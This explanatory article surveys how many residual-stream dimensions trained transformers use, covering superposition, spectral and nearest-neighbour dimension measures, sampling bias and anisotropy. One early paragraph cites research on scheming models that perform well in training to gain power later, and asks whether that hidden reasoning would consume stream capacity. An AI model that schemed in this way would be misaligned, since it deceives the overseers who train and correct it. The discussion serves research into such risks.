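# How many dimensions of the residual stream trained transformers use

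## The residual stream and the question of how full it is

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes at each position how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. For each token in the text, the network keeps a working state called the residual stream, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back to it. The designers fix the vector's length, called the model's width, before training. The width is 768 in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 4,096 in the larger and later Mistral 7B.

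Published estimates of how much of the residual stream's width trained models use range from well under 1% to about 90%, mostly because researchers measured different things. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, calls the question of how many dimensions a model uses ill-posed until one says what they are used for.

The question also comes up in debates about deceptive AI. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) discusses models that perform well in training in order to gain power later, and points out that such a model has to do extra reasoning, which might lower its training performance. Some people also argue that this extra reasoning would take up room in the stream that the main task needs. The strength of this argument depends on how much room is left.

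### From a token to a prediction

When a transformer processes the text "The capital of France is", it looks up the last token, "is", in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. That vector becomes the first content of the residual stream at this position. GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the token's position in the text. At this point, the stream holds little beyond the token's identity and position.

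The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, 12 in GPT-2 small and 32 in Mistral 7B. Each block consists of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, reads the streams at those positions through a linear map, and adds the weighted result to the stream at "is". This is how information about France can reach that position. The MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

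No layer overwrites the stream. The vector that arrives at any layer is therefore an exact sum of the token's embedding, the position vector if there is one, and whatever each earlier head and neuron has added, as Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes out. (Most models also rescale the vector before each layer reads it, which changes little in this picture.)

After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. If the earlier layers have processed the prompt correctly, "Paris" gets one of the highest probabilities.

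### Directions and variance

The layers read and write through linear maps that mix all 768 numbers, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust every weight matrix to match, and have the same model with entirely different numbers. The 768 numbers therefore can't be treated as slots that are either full or empty. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated a 200-million-parameter model with a slightly simplified rescaling step, and its prediction error hardly changed. In ordinary trained models, a few coordinates do stand out with very large values. Elhage and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of Adam, the usual training algorithm, since transformers trained without this alignment to particular coordinates performed just as well.

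The useful unit is the direction, which is any unit vector in the 768-dimensional space, whether or not it lies along a coordinate axis. An activation's position along a direction is a single number. A set of directions spans a subspace, which contains every linear combination of them. When two directions are orthogonal (at right angles), moving an activation along one doesn't change its position along the other. A stream of width 768 has at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions, regardless of training.

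To find where a model's activations lie, researchers run it on a large text and record the stream at one layer for many tokens. They subtract the average vector and find the direction along which the recorded vectors vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component, up to the 768th, is the direction of greatest variance orthogonal to all the earlier ones. If the first few components account for nearly all the variance, the cloud of activations is close to flat, like a sheet of paper in a room.

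Quemy found that two of the 768 components in GPT-2 small's residual stream hold 90% of the variance at the final layer. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, got the same figure after block 3. There are several ways to calculate a single dimension from the components' variances, and their results can differ considerably.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers have found features for the part of speech of the current word, the number of characters in a line of text and the Golden Gate Bridge. They commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the stream, or to a small subspace, and that the feature is more strongly present the further an activation lies along that direction. Much evidence supports this, including many experiments in which pushing an activation along such a direction changes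 the output accordingly, but it remains a hypothesis about features in general.

If every feature needed its own orthogonal direction, a model could have no more features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied toy networks trained to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the networks gave the most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks kept more features than they had dimensions, for example by placing pairs in opposite directions. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, a small error in reading one feature whenever others that overlap with it are active. Rare features cause less interference because they are seldom active together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), important features and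 those that are often active tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones are easier to pack together. In the toy networks of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the overlap between features grows as more of them share the same space.

If the residual stream stores features in superposition, each additional feature adds some noise when the model reads the others. The stream therefore has no fixed number of slots. It is full when the noise from another feature would hurt the model more than the feature would help.

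### A shared channel of limited bandwidth

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, and much later work starts from this description. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through it. When a head adds a vector in some subspace, any later layer whose weights read that subspace can pick it up. A single head works in a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and not interact. Whatever a layer adds stays in place until another layer subtracts it, so the stream's dimensions resemble memory or bandwidth.

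The 2021 paper reports a principal component analysis of the embedding and unembedding matrices. In wide models, it found that both concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the width free for the layers in between.

However, the demand on the stream is large. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each block and nearly 37,000 in the whole model, all of which read from and write to a vector of 768 numbers. Elhage and colleagues give the example of layer 25 in a 50-layer model. The layers before it have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, as do the layers after it, and the earlier neurons can only pass information to the later ones through the stream.

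They also saw hints that some components free up space. Certain neurons write nearly the negative of what they read, and certain heads attend mostly to the present token and add back a negated copy of what they read. Both would erase information that an earlier layer wrote. The team acknowledges that the evidence is thin, since such a component might delete information only under particular conditions and for reasons unrelated to space.

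The ratio of 100 to 1 shows that bandwidth could be scarce but doesn't prove that it is, because many neurons are inactive on any given token and many of the active ones may carry overlapping information. Experiments that change the size of the stream are more direct. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (Mak and Flanigan, 2025) replaced the vector with a matrix whose size can be increased without increasing compute or model size, and performance improved.

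The picture of separate channels has held up better. For every pair of heads in seven models where the later head could receive the earlier one's output, Wang computed from the weights alone how much the directions the earlier head writes to overlap with those the later head reads from. The expected overlap between two randomly oriented subspaces is known exactly, and between 70% and 89% of the pairs were far from it, some much higher and others much lower. Training evidently aligns some pairs and keeps others apart. Because the method uses no text, it shows which channels the weights allow but not how many of them are in use at a given moment.

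### Three senses of "used"

A direction in the residual stream can count as used if activations vary along it, if later layers read it, or if removing it makes the output worse. A direction often meets some of these criteria but not others.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction causally disconnected if activations vary along it across inputs but no later component reads it. The clearest cases are inside MLP layers. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Many more components read from the residual stream, so a direction that none of them uses should be harder to find there.

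The opposite case is the dormant direction. Activations hardly vary along it, yet a push along it would change the output. A layer that began to store something there would disturb whatever reads it, so the direction is not free to use, even though its low variance makes it look empty.

Different later layers also read different directions in the stream. Quemy reduced GPT-2 small's residual stream to 64 dimensions at layer 6 and ran the remaining blocks on the result. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 29 to 264 when Quemy kept the 64 directions that most affect the final readout, but only to 130 with the 64 directions of highest variance. Blocks 7 to 11 amplify directions that the readout would ignore, so the readout is a poor guide to which directions matter in the middle of the network.

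At the final layer, variance is a poor guide to how much a direction matters. Quemy removed all variation along the two directions that hold 90% of GPT-2's variance, and prediction was as good as before. Keeping only the top 32 directions, which hold 99% of the variance, raised perplexity from 29 to 269. Salfati explains results like these by treating a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to changes along it. In GPT-2, this sensitivity was roughly even across all 768 dimensions, so a direction with little variance can still matter, and hundreds of them together matter a great deal.

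Removal can miss things, although it looks like the most decisive of the three tests. The model may hold the same information in a second place, or normally inactive components may take over when the first copy is removed, as Makelov and colleagues note. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also points out that any score computed from the output misses changes that the unembedding barely picks up, even when they are large inside the stream.

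How much of the residual stream a model appears to need can depend on the task used to test it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a recent Anthropic paper, isolates a component of the stream in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents words the model is disposed to say, now or later. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Deleting its most active parts over a wide band of layers left most predictions on ordinary text unchanged, but accuracy on questions that take two steps of reasoning fell to near zero.

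The component accounts for 10% of the variance but can use much more than 10% of the width. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), it holds a few dozen concepts at a time. These concepts change from moment to moment, and in the layers where the component is active, the directions available for them span most of the stream.

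## How dimension is computed, and why the numbers differ

Most published figures for the dimension of a residual stream are computed from the variances along its principal components, and others from the distances between neighbouring activations. On the same set of activations, common formulas can give results as far apart as 4 and 927. Recording different tokens can change the result of a single formula by just as much.

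### Measures based on the spectrum

Researchers centre n activations by subtracting their mean, then stack them as the rows of an n × d matrix, where d is the width of the stream. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the principal components and a singular value σ for each. The variance v along a component is σ²/n, so σ is proportional to the standard deviation. The variances, in descending order, are called the spectrum.

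The simplest measure is the number of components needed to reach 90% of the total variance, counting from the largest down. The threshold is a convention. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) gives 80% as a common choice in research on brain recordings.

The participation ratio needs no threshold:

participation ratio = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

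If D of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. In general, the ratio is 1 divided by the chance that two units of variance, picked independently at random, belong to the same component. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that a new direction with a tiny variance barely changes the ratio but raises the rank of the matrix by 1.

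The effective rank is based on entropy. One divides each variance by the total to get shares pᵢ that sum to 1, and then calculates:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The result is the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy. Researchers use the name for two calculations. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) uses shares of the squared singular values, which are the same as shares of the variance. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses shares of the unsquared singular values. Taking the square root makes the shares more even, so the version based on singular values is never lower than the version based on variances, and it is often much higher.

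*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) uses a similar variant of the participation ratio, with singular values in place of variances.

None of these measures depends on the overall size of the activations, so they would stay the same if every activation doubled in length. This means they can disagree with total variance, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a study of how varied language models' answers are. They collected 750 metaphors on each of twelve topics and converted each metaphor into a vector with a text-embedding model. The metaphors about time were among the least varied by total variance but among the most varied by effective rank and participation ratio, because the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

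### One spectrum, several answers

If one of 1,000 directions has variance 1,000 and the other 999 each have variance 1, the total variance is 1,999, and the first direction holds just over half of it.

Ninety percent of the variance is 1,799.1. The large direction accounts for 1,000 of that, and covering the remaining 799.1 takes another 800 directions, so the count is 801. This count depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 601 at 80% and 1 at 50%.

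Suppose one direction has variance 1,000 and 999 others have variance 1 each. The participation ratio is then 1,999² / (1,000² + 999), or about 4. The large direction contributes 99.9% of the denominator, so the ratio barely depends on how many directions share the remaining variance. If that remaining variance were spread over ten times as many directions, the ratio would still be about 4. In general, a direction that holds a share s of the variance keeps the participation ratio below 1/s², however many other directions there are.

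For the effective rank over variances, the large direction's share of 0.5 contributes 0.35 to the entropy, and the 999 small shares together contribute 3.80. The total entropy is 4.15, and its exponential, the effective rank, is about 63. Here the number of small directions matters, but only moderately, since together they hold half of the variance.

If we use singular values instead, the large direction has a value of 31.6 (the square root of 1,000) and the others have 1 each, ignoring a common factor. The large direction's share falls from 50% to 3%, the entropy rises to 6.83, and the effective rank is about 927. Hadfield's variant of the participation ratio gives 531.

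A low participation ratio thus shows that a few directions hold most of the variance, but the others may still hold some. A high effective rank over singular values shows that most directions vary by a meaningful amount relative to the largest, even if they hold little of the variance. Effective rank is usually more relevant to whether the residual stream has spare room, because directions with little variance can still affect the output.

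The measures don't always rank in the same order. If the large variance were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, one component would account for more than 90% of the variance, and the effective rank over singular values would fall to 63.

Without an outlier, the measures agree much better. Suppose that 1,000 singular values fall evenly from a maximum to nearly zero. Then 536 components hold 90% of the variance, the participation ratio is 556, and the effective rank is 649 over variances and 824 over singular values. Hadfield shows that the participation ratio over singular values is three quarters of the width in this case, or 750. The weakest fifth of the directions hold less than 1% of the variance, so even here an effective rank of 824 doesn't mean that the model uses 82% of the directions equally.

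Hadfield also considered singular values that follow a power law, where the probability that a value exceeds t is proportional to 1/t^α. If α is 3, the measure again settles at 75% of the width as the width grows. If α is 2 or less, the percentage shrinks towards zero, so two models whose spectra follow the same power law could appear to use different fractions of their width simply because one is wider.

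Researchers also apply these formulas to things other than activations, which adds to the confusion. Fernando and Guitchounts report an effective rank of about 7 out of 4,096 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They use the derivatives of all the layers in between to calculate how small changes to the stream at the first layer affect its final state. The low rank means that changes along most directions have comparatively little effect by the end. It doesn't measure how many directions activations occupy, so it doesn't contradict the figure of around 90% that Wang and colleagues report for residual streams.

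### A curve through 1,000 dimensions

All the measures so far are linear. They count straight directions, so they can be high even when very few things about the data vary.

Suppose a point moves along a closed curve in 1,000 dimensions as an angle t goes from 0 to 360 degrees. Its first two coordinates are cos t and sin t, the next two are cos 2t and sin 2t, and so on up to cos 500t and sin 500t. Over a full turn, every coordinate has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. Capturing 90% of the variance therefore takes 900 components, and the participation ratio and both versions of the effective rank are exactly 1,000, the maximum, even though the angle alone determines the point's position.

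The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. For the curve it is 1. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a real example from mouse brains, where the activity of cells that track head direction lies on a ring. The ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it twists through the space of possible activity, so its linear dimension is much larger.

They suggest that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information a group of neurons encodes, while the linear dimension reflects how that information is arranged for use. A twisted arrangement can make it easier to extract different variables with weighted sums, without interference.

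This distinction matters in a transformer because the layers read the stream through linear maps. A low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply that much of the width is free. If a model kept a single variable on the winding curve, that variable would occupy every direction in the 1,000-dimensional space, and any other information would have to share directions with it.

The intrinsic dimension can also be larger than the participation ratio. If activations follow a normal distribution with the spectrum from the worked example, they vary independently in all 1,000 directions, so their intrinsic dimension is 1,000, although their participation ratio is 4.

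### Estimates from nearest neighbours

Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. On a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface it multiplies the number by 4, and in d dimensions by 2ᵈ. Smooth curved shapes look flat from close enough, so the rule also holds for them if the points are dense enough and evenly spread over each small neighbourhood.

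Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the distances from one point to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest, and so on. The maximum likelihood estimator that Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004 uses the ratios between the distance to the k-th neighbour, rₖ, and the distances to all the nearer ones. If the points are evenly spread, the logarithm of such a ratio is 1/d on average. The estimate at one point is therefore:

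d ≈ (k − 1) / Σ log(rₖ / rⱼ), where j runs from 1 to k − 1

Averaging over all points then gives one figure for the data set.

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ of the distances from a point to its second and first nearest neighbours. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius. The ratio exceeds μ only if the nearest neighbour lies within a smaller ball of radius r₂/μ. In d dimensions, the smaller ball takes up a fraction 1/μᵈ of the volume, so this is the probability of a ratio above μ. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points in one dimension, but for only about one in 1,000 in ten dimensions.

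The method's main attraction is that the density of the points cancels out of the ratio. Facco and colleagues sort the ratios μ, find the fraction F that lies below each value, and plot −log(1 − F) against log μ. The plotted points should fall on a straight line through the origin, whose slope d is the estimated dimension. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) also gives a closed formula for the estimate, which is the number of data points divided by the sum of their values of log μ.

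Facco and colleagues tried the method on 2,500 points from shapes of known dimension. For a 14-dimensional cube, with opposite faces joined so that it had no edges, they got 14.09. For a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they got 2.01. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many distant outliers, they got only 6.05, because a few very large ratios tilted the line. Discarding the largest 10% of ratios raised the estimate to 22.16, and they made this a standard step.

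TwoNN is sensitive to noise, however, because it uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions and added a little random noise. The spiral has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99 because, at the scale of the first two neighbours, the noise spread the points in all three dimensions.

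More data can make the estimate worse when the points are noisy. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, neighbouring points were far enough apart for the noise not to matter, and the estimate was 2. With larger samples, the neighbours were closer together and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the calculation on smaller and smaller samples and looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays the same.

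Denti and colleagues developed GRIDE, short for generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, to change the scale without discarding data. It replaces the first and second neighbours with any two neighbours n₁ and n₂, where n₁ is the nearer. If μ now stands for the ratio of their distances, its probability density, as *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) writes it out, is:

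f(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) B(n₂ − n₁, n₁)]

B is the beta function, a standard normalising factor. The estimate is the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely. Researchers often choose the k-th and 2k-th neighbours. The number of neighbours doubles between these two distances, so their ratio should be close to 2^(1/d). For k = 1, the formula reduces to the TwoNN formula. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) states that for larger k the estimate has no closed formula and has to be found numerically. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that a closed formula exists when the two neighbours are consecutive, and that for the first and second neighbours it matches the maximum likelihood estimator for k = 2.

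*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) applies GRIDE to language models and selects k from a range where the estimate levels off. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation* describes the choice of k as a trade-off, in which more distant neighbours reduce the effect of noise but make uneven density and curvature more of a problem. The first paper's description of GRIDE as relaxing TwoNN's assumption that points are evenly spread is misleading, because a larger k requires an even spread over a larger neighbourhood.

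All these methods also become less reliable in high dimensions. When the dimension d is 100, a point's second-nearest neighbor is typically only 1.007 times as far away as its nearest, and the number of points needed to fill the space evenly grows exponentially with d. Denti and colleagues therefore advise treating estimates in high dimensions as lower bounds.

Hadfield derives a link between the neighbour-based and the linear measures. For a cloud of normally distributed points, the squared distance between two points is a sum of random terms, one for each direction. Hadfield approximates this sum with a simpler distribution that has a single parameter for its number of dimensions, and shows that TwoNN should return roughly that parameter, which is a participation ratio. (Hadfield defines it over singular values, but squared distances weight each direction by its variance, so the argument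 leads to the ordinary version.) The approximation matches the mean and variance of the squared distances, but nearest neighbours depend on the smallest ones, so it can fail badly when one direction dominates.

The table shows each measure's value for the three examples. The figures for the neighbour-based methods assume normally distributed activations in the first two examples and unlimited data in all three.

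| Measure | Calculation | One variance of 1,000 and 999 of 1 | 1,000 singular values falling evenly | Curve through 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 90% of variance | Add variances from the largest down | 801 | 536 | 900 |
| Participation ratio | (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ² | 4 | 556 | 1,000 |
| Participation ratio over singular values | (Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ² | 531 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Effective rank over variances | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = vᵢ / Σ vⱼ | 63 | 649 | 1,000 |
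| Effective rank over singular values | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ | 927 | 824 | 1,000 |
| Maximum likelihood | Ratios of the k-th distance to all shorter ones | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| TwoNN | Ratio of the second distance to the first | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| GRIDE | Ratio of two chosen distances, often the 2k-th to the k-th | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Real data sets are far too small to reach 1,000 in the last three rows. Even the curve needs thousands of points, because with only 100, most would be about equally far apart and the estimate would be well above 1.

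### Centring, tokens and text

Most researchers centre the activations, meaning they subtract the average, before calculating a spectrum. Skipping this step can change the result greatly. Suppose activations have variance 1 in each of 1,000 directions and their average is a vector of length 32. The centred participation ratio is 1,000. Without centring, the average counts as variation, so the value for its direction rises from 1 to about 1,000 and the ratio drops to about 4. Centring doesn't affect neighbour-based estimates, because shifting every point by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged.

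Chun and colleagues distinguish this kind of centring from subtracting from each activation the mean of its own coordinates, which is part of layer normalisation, the rescaling step in models such as GPT-2. Subtracting the coordinate mean leaves most of the average activation in place, so the two procedures generally give different dimensions.

The choice of tokens matters just as much. In many models, the first token of a text has a massive activation, meaning that a few of its coordinates are far larger than those of other tokens. Suppose one token in 1,000 has an activation about 32 times as long as usual, always in the same direction, while the rest have variance 1 in each of the 1,000 directions. The rare tokens raise the variance along their direction to about 1,000, which gives the same spectrum as the worked example. Leaving out these 0.1% of tokens would raise the participation ratio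 from 4 to 1,000.

Wang and colleagues drop any activation whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean, which should remove most activations of this kind. This filter may partly explain why results for GPT-2 small differ so much. Wang and colleagues report an effective rank of 656 out of 768 for the middle layer, whereas Quemy and Salfati found that two components hold 90% of the variance at other layers. Much of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues compute effective rank from singular values. But if two of 768 components hold 90% of the variance, an effective rank computed this way can't exceed about 550, so the remaining difference must come from the layer, the text or the filter.

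Some researchers record activations at every token in a large body of text, and others record them only at the last token of each passage. Chun and colleagues used the last tokens of single sentences, and Fernando and Guitchounts used the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia passages when they studied correlations between coordinates. Sampling last tokens avoids the first token and prevents long texts from contributing many similar activations. But most sentences end in a punctuation mark, so a sample of last tokens misses much of the variation that comes from the tokens themselves.

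A third option is to use all the tokens of a single prompt. Subtracting the average removes what the tokens have in common, such as the language and the topic, so the result describes only the variation within that prompt. Wang and colleagues also note that activations from one document tend to be highly correlated, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 from different documents. A broad sample of all tokens is better for estimating how many dimensions a model uses in total, while a single prompt is better for estimating how many it uses at one time.

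The measured dimension also depends on the kind of text. In the middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has a width of 4,096, Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank for the residual stream of 3,140 on Chinese text and 2,000 on computer code. The effective rank of what the layers add to the stream hardly changed. It was 3,558 on Chinese text and 3,495 on code for the MLP output, and 2,356 and 2,410 for the attention output. A low figure from a narrow data set may therefore reflect the data more than the model.

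### Sample size

Too few activations make the participation ratio too low. After centring, n activations can vary along at most n − 1 directions, so 483 sentences with one activation each can't show more than 482 dimensions, whatever the model's width. The ratio is biased downward even when it is far below this limit.

Chun and colleagues derived a simple approximation for it. If one records Q neurons for P inputs, then on average:

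1 / measured ratio ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / true ratio

In brain research, P and Q both count samples from something much larger. In a language model, one can record every coordinate of the stream, so only the 1/P term matters. If activations were spread perfectly evenly over a stream of width 4,096, the measured participation ratio would be about 2,900 with 10,000 tokens. With 483 tokens it would be about 430, and the stream would seem to use only about a tenth of its dimensions. A true ratio of 4 would hardly change in either case, so the bias mostly affects high values and can hide real differences between them.

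The formula assumes that P, Q and the true ratio are large and that all activations have about the same length. When lengths vary, the effective number of inputs is smaller. If one token in 1,000 has a squared length 1,000 times that of the others, 1,000 tokens count as about 4 in the more general version of the formula.

Small samples bias the participation ratio downward because its denominator is, up to a constant, the average squared similarity between pairs of activations. Some of these pairs consist of an activation and itself, and so have a very high similarity. Their share is practically zero in an unlimited sample but noticeable in a small one, where they raise the denominator and lower the ratio.

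Chun and colleagues propose a correction that averages only over distinct activations. Centring introduces terms that involve three or four activations, which must also all be different, so the method needs at least four. The corrected numerator and denominator are each right on average, but dividing one by the other brings back a small bias, which is negligible unless the sample is tiny.

They first tested the correction on artificial data with a true ratio of 50. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the uncorrected result would be about 29 according to the approximation, while the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They then ran a Llama 3 model of width 4,096 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low at every layer, though it still rose towards the middle of the network and then fell.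 The corrected ratio hardly depended on the number of sentences and showed finer differences between layers.

The corrected ratio can also give an intrinsic dimension. Chun and colleagues calculate it for only the activations within a small distance of a given point, where a curved shape is nearly flat, and then average over all points. On noisy artificial data, this method recovered the true local dimension, while TwoNN greatly overestimated it.

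Wang and colleagues recorded 10 million activations for each spectrum to address the problem of sample size. They computed the effective rank of one layer's attention output in Llama 3.1 8B five times, using different tokens each time, and got an average of 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The five runs could share a bias that repetition wouldn't reveal, but it should be small because there were more than 2,400 activations per dimension. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the measured variances would lie between about 0.96 and 1.04 with this many activations, and between about 0.13 and 2.7 with only 10,000.

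## Anisotropy, rogue dimensions and massive activations

A few very large values can make the residual stream appear to use fewer dimensions than it does. In most transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take much larger values than the rest, and in many, one or two tokens in each text have activation vectors hundreds of times as long as those of other tokens. These outliers dominate several common measures, including the one used in the first reports that language models leave most of their dimensions unused.

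### Random words that look alike

The cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the angle between them, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If activations were spread evenly over all directions, random pairs would have an average similarity of about 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, sampled 1,000 words from different sentences and calculated this average in every layer of GPT-2, BERT and an older model called ELMo. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in the last layer, where the vectors for unrelated words pointed in nearly the same direction.

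Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy and often describe the activations as lying in a narrow cone. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) states the natural worry that transformers leave most of the capacity of their high-dimensional spaces unused.

A high average cosine similarity doesn't show that activations use few dimensions. If every activation is the sum of one fixed vector and a smaller part that differs from token to token, any two activations will be similar, even if the varying part fills every direction. When activations have about the same length, an average similarity of 0.9 means that the fixed vector accounts for about 90% of the squared length. The other 10% could lie in a few directions or in all of them, and the average similarity would be the same.

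### Splitting the similarity by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates the similarity comes from. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Averaging each term over many pairs gives that coordinate's contribution to the anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models, each with 12 layers and a width of 768. If the anisotropy were spread evenly across the coordinates, each would contribute about 0.13% of the total. The table shows their results for the most anisotropic layer of each model.

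| Model | Layer | Average similarity | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The coordinates that contribute most to the average similarity between representations are called rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. With the five largest contributors removed, the average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models.

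A coordinate that always equals 180 would raise every similarity equally and disappear when the activations are centred. A coordinate that varies widely is a bigger problem, because it also controls which pairs look more similar than others, and centring doesn't remove it. To find out which kind the models had, Timkey and van Schijndel compared the similarities before and after deleting the top coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer, the similarities without the top three coordinates explained only 23% of the variance in the original similarities. In XLNet's last layer, the figure was 3% after deleting a single coordinate. These rogue dimensions therefore have both a large average and a large variance. They probably make up much of the two components that hold 90% of the variance at GPT-2's final layer in Quemy's analysis.

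A simple remedy is to standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all 768 coordinates count equally. Timkey and van Schijndel checked the result against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising improved the match in almost every layer, except for the early layers of BERT. Earlier work had suggested that the last layers lose information about word meaning, but after standardising they matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, because the information was still present in the small coordinates. Subtracting the mean without rescaling barely improved the match in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary most.

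The same study set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate the similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between influence on similarity and influence on predictions was milder in BERT. Rogue dimensions in all four models responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text. This information is useful, but it is a small part of what a language model has to represent.

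*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) reaches a different conclusion for BERT-type models. The later layers stayed highly anisotropic even when the models were fine-tuned with a term that rewards an even spread. The paper takes this as evidence that outlier dimensions in those layers are crucial to the models' decisions. But the term mainly affected the early layers, so the outliers may have survived because it put little pressure on them.

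### Why activations share a direction

An early explanation attributes anisotropy to rare tokens. Training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all others. A rare token is almost never correct, so training keeps pushing its embedding in the same direction, and over time the embeddings drift together. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) cites earlier findings that subtracting the average from these models' representations makes them almost perfectly isotropic, or evenly spread.

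Rare tokens do not seem to be the whole cause of anisotropy. Godey and colleagues found that models that read single characters or bytes, and so have few rare symbols, are at least as anisotropic as ordinary ones. In three families of speech transformers, the average similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers were also anisotropic, whereas most convolutional networks, an older design for images without self-attention, were not.

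They suggest that attention itself favours a shared direction. Adding the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block sharpened its attention, concentrating the weights on fewer tokens. During BERT training, the vectors that determine the attention weights drifted along a common axis as attention grew sharper. Anisotropy may therefore be a by-product of learning to attend selectively. However, "inherent" is too strong a word, because the untrained block made its inputs only slightly more similar to one another and two of the vision transformers had little anisotropy.

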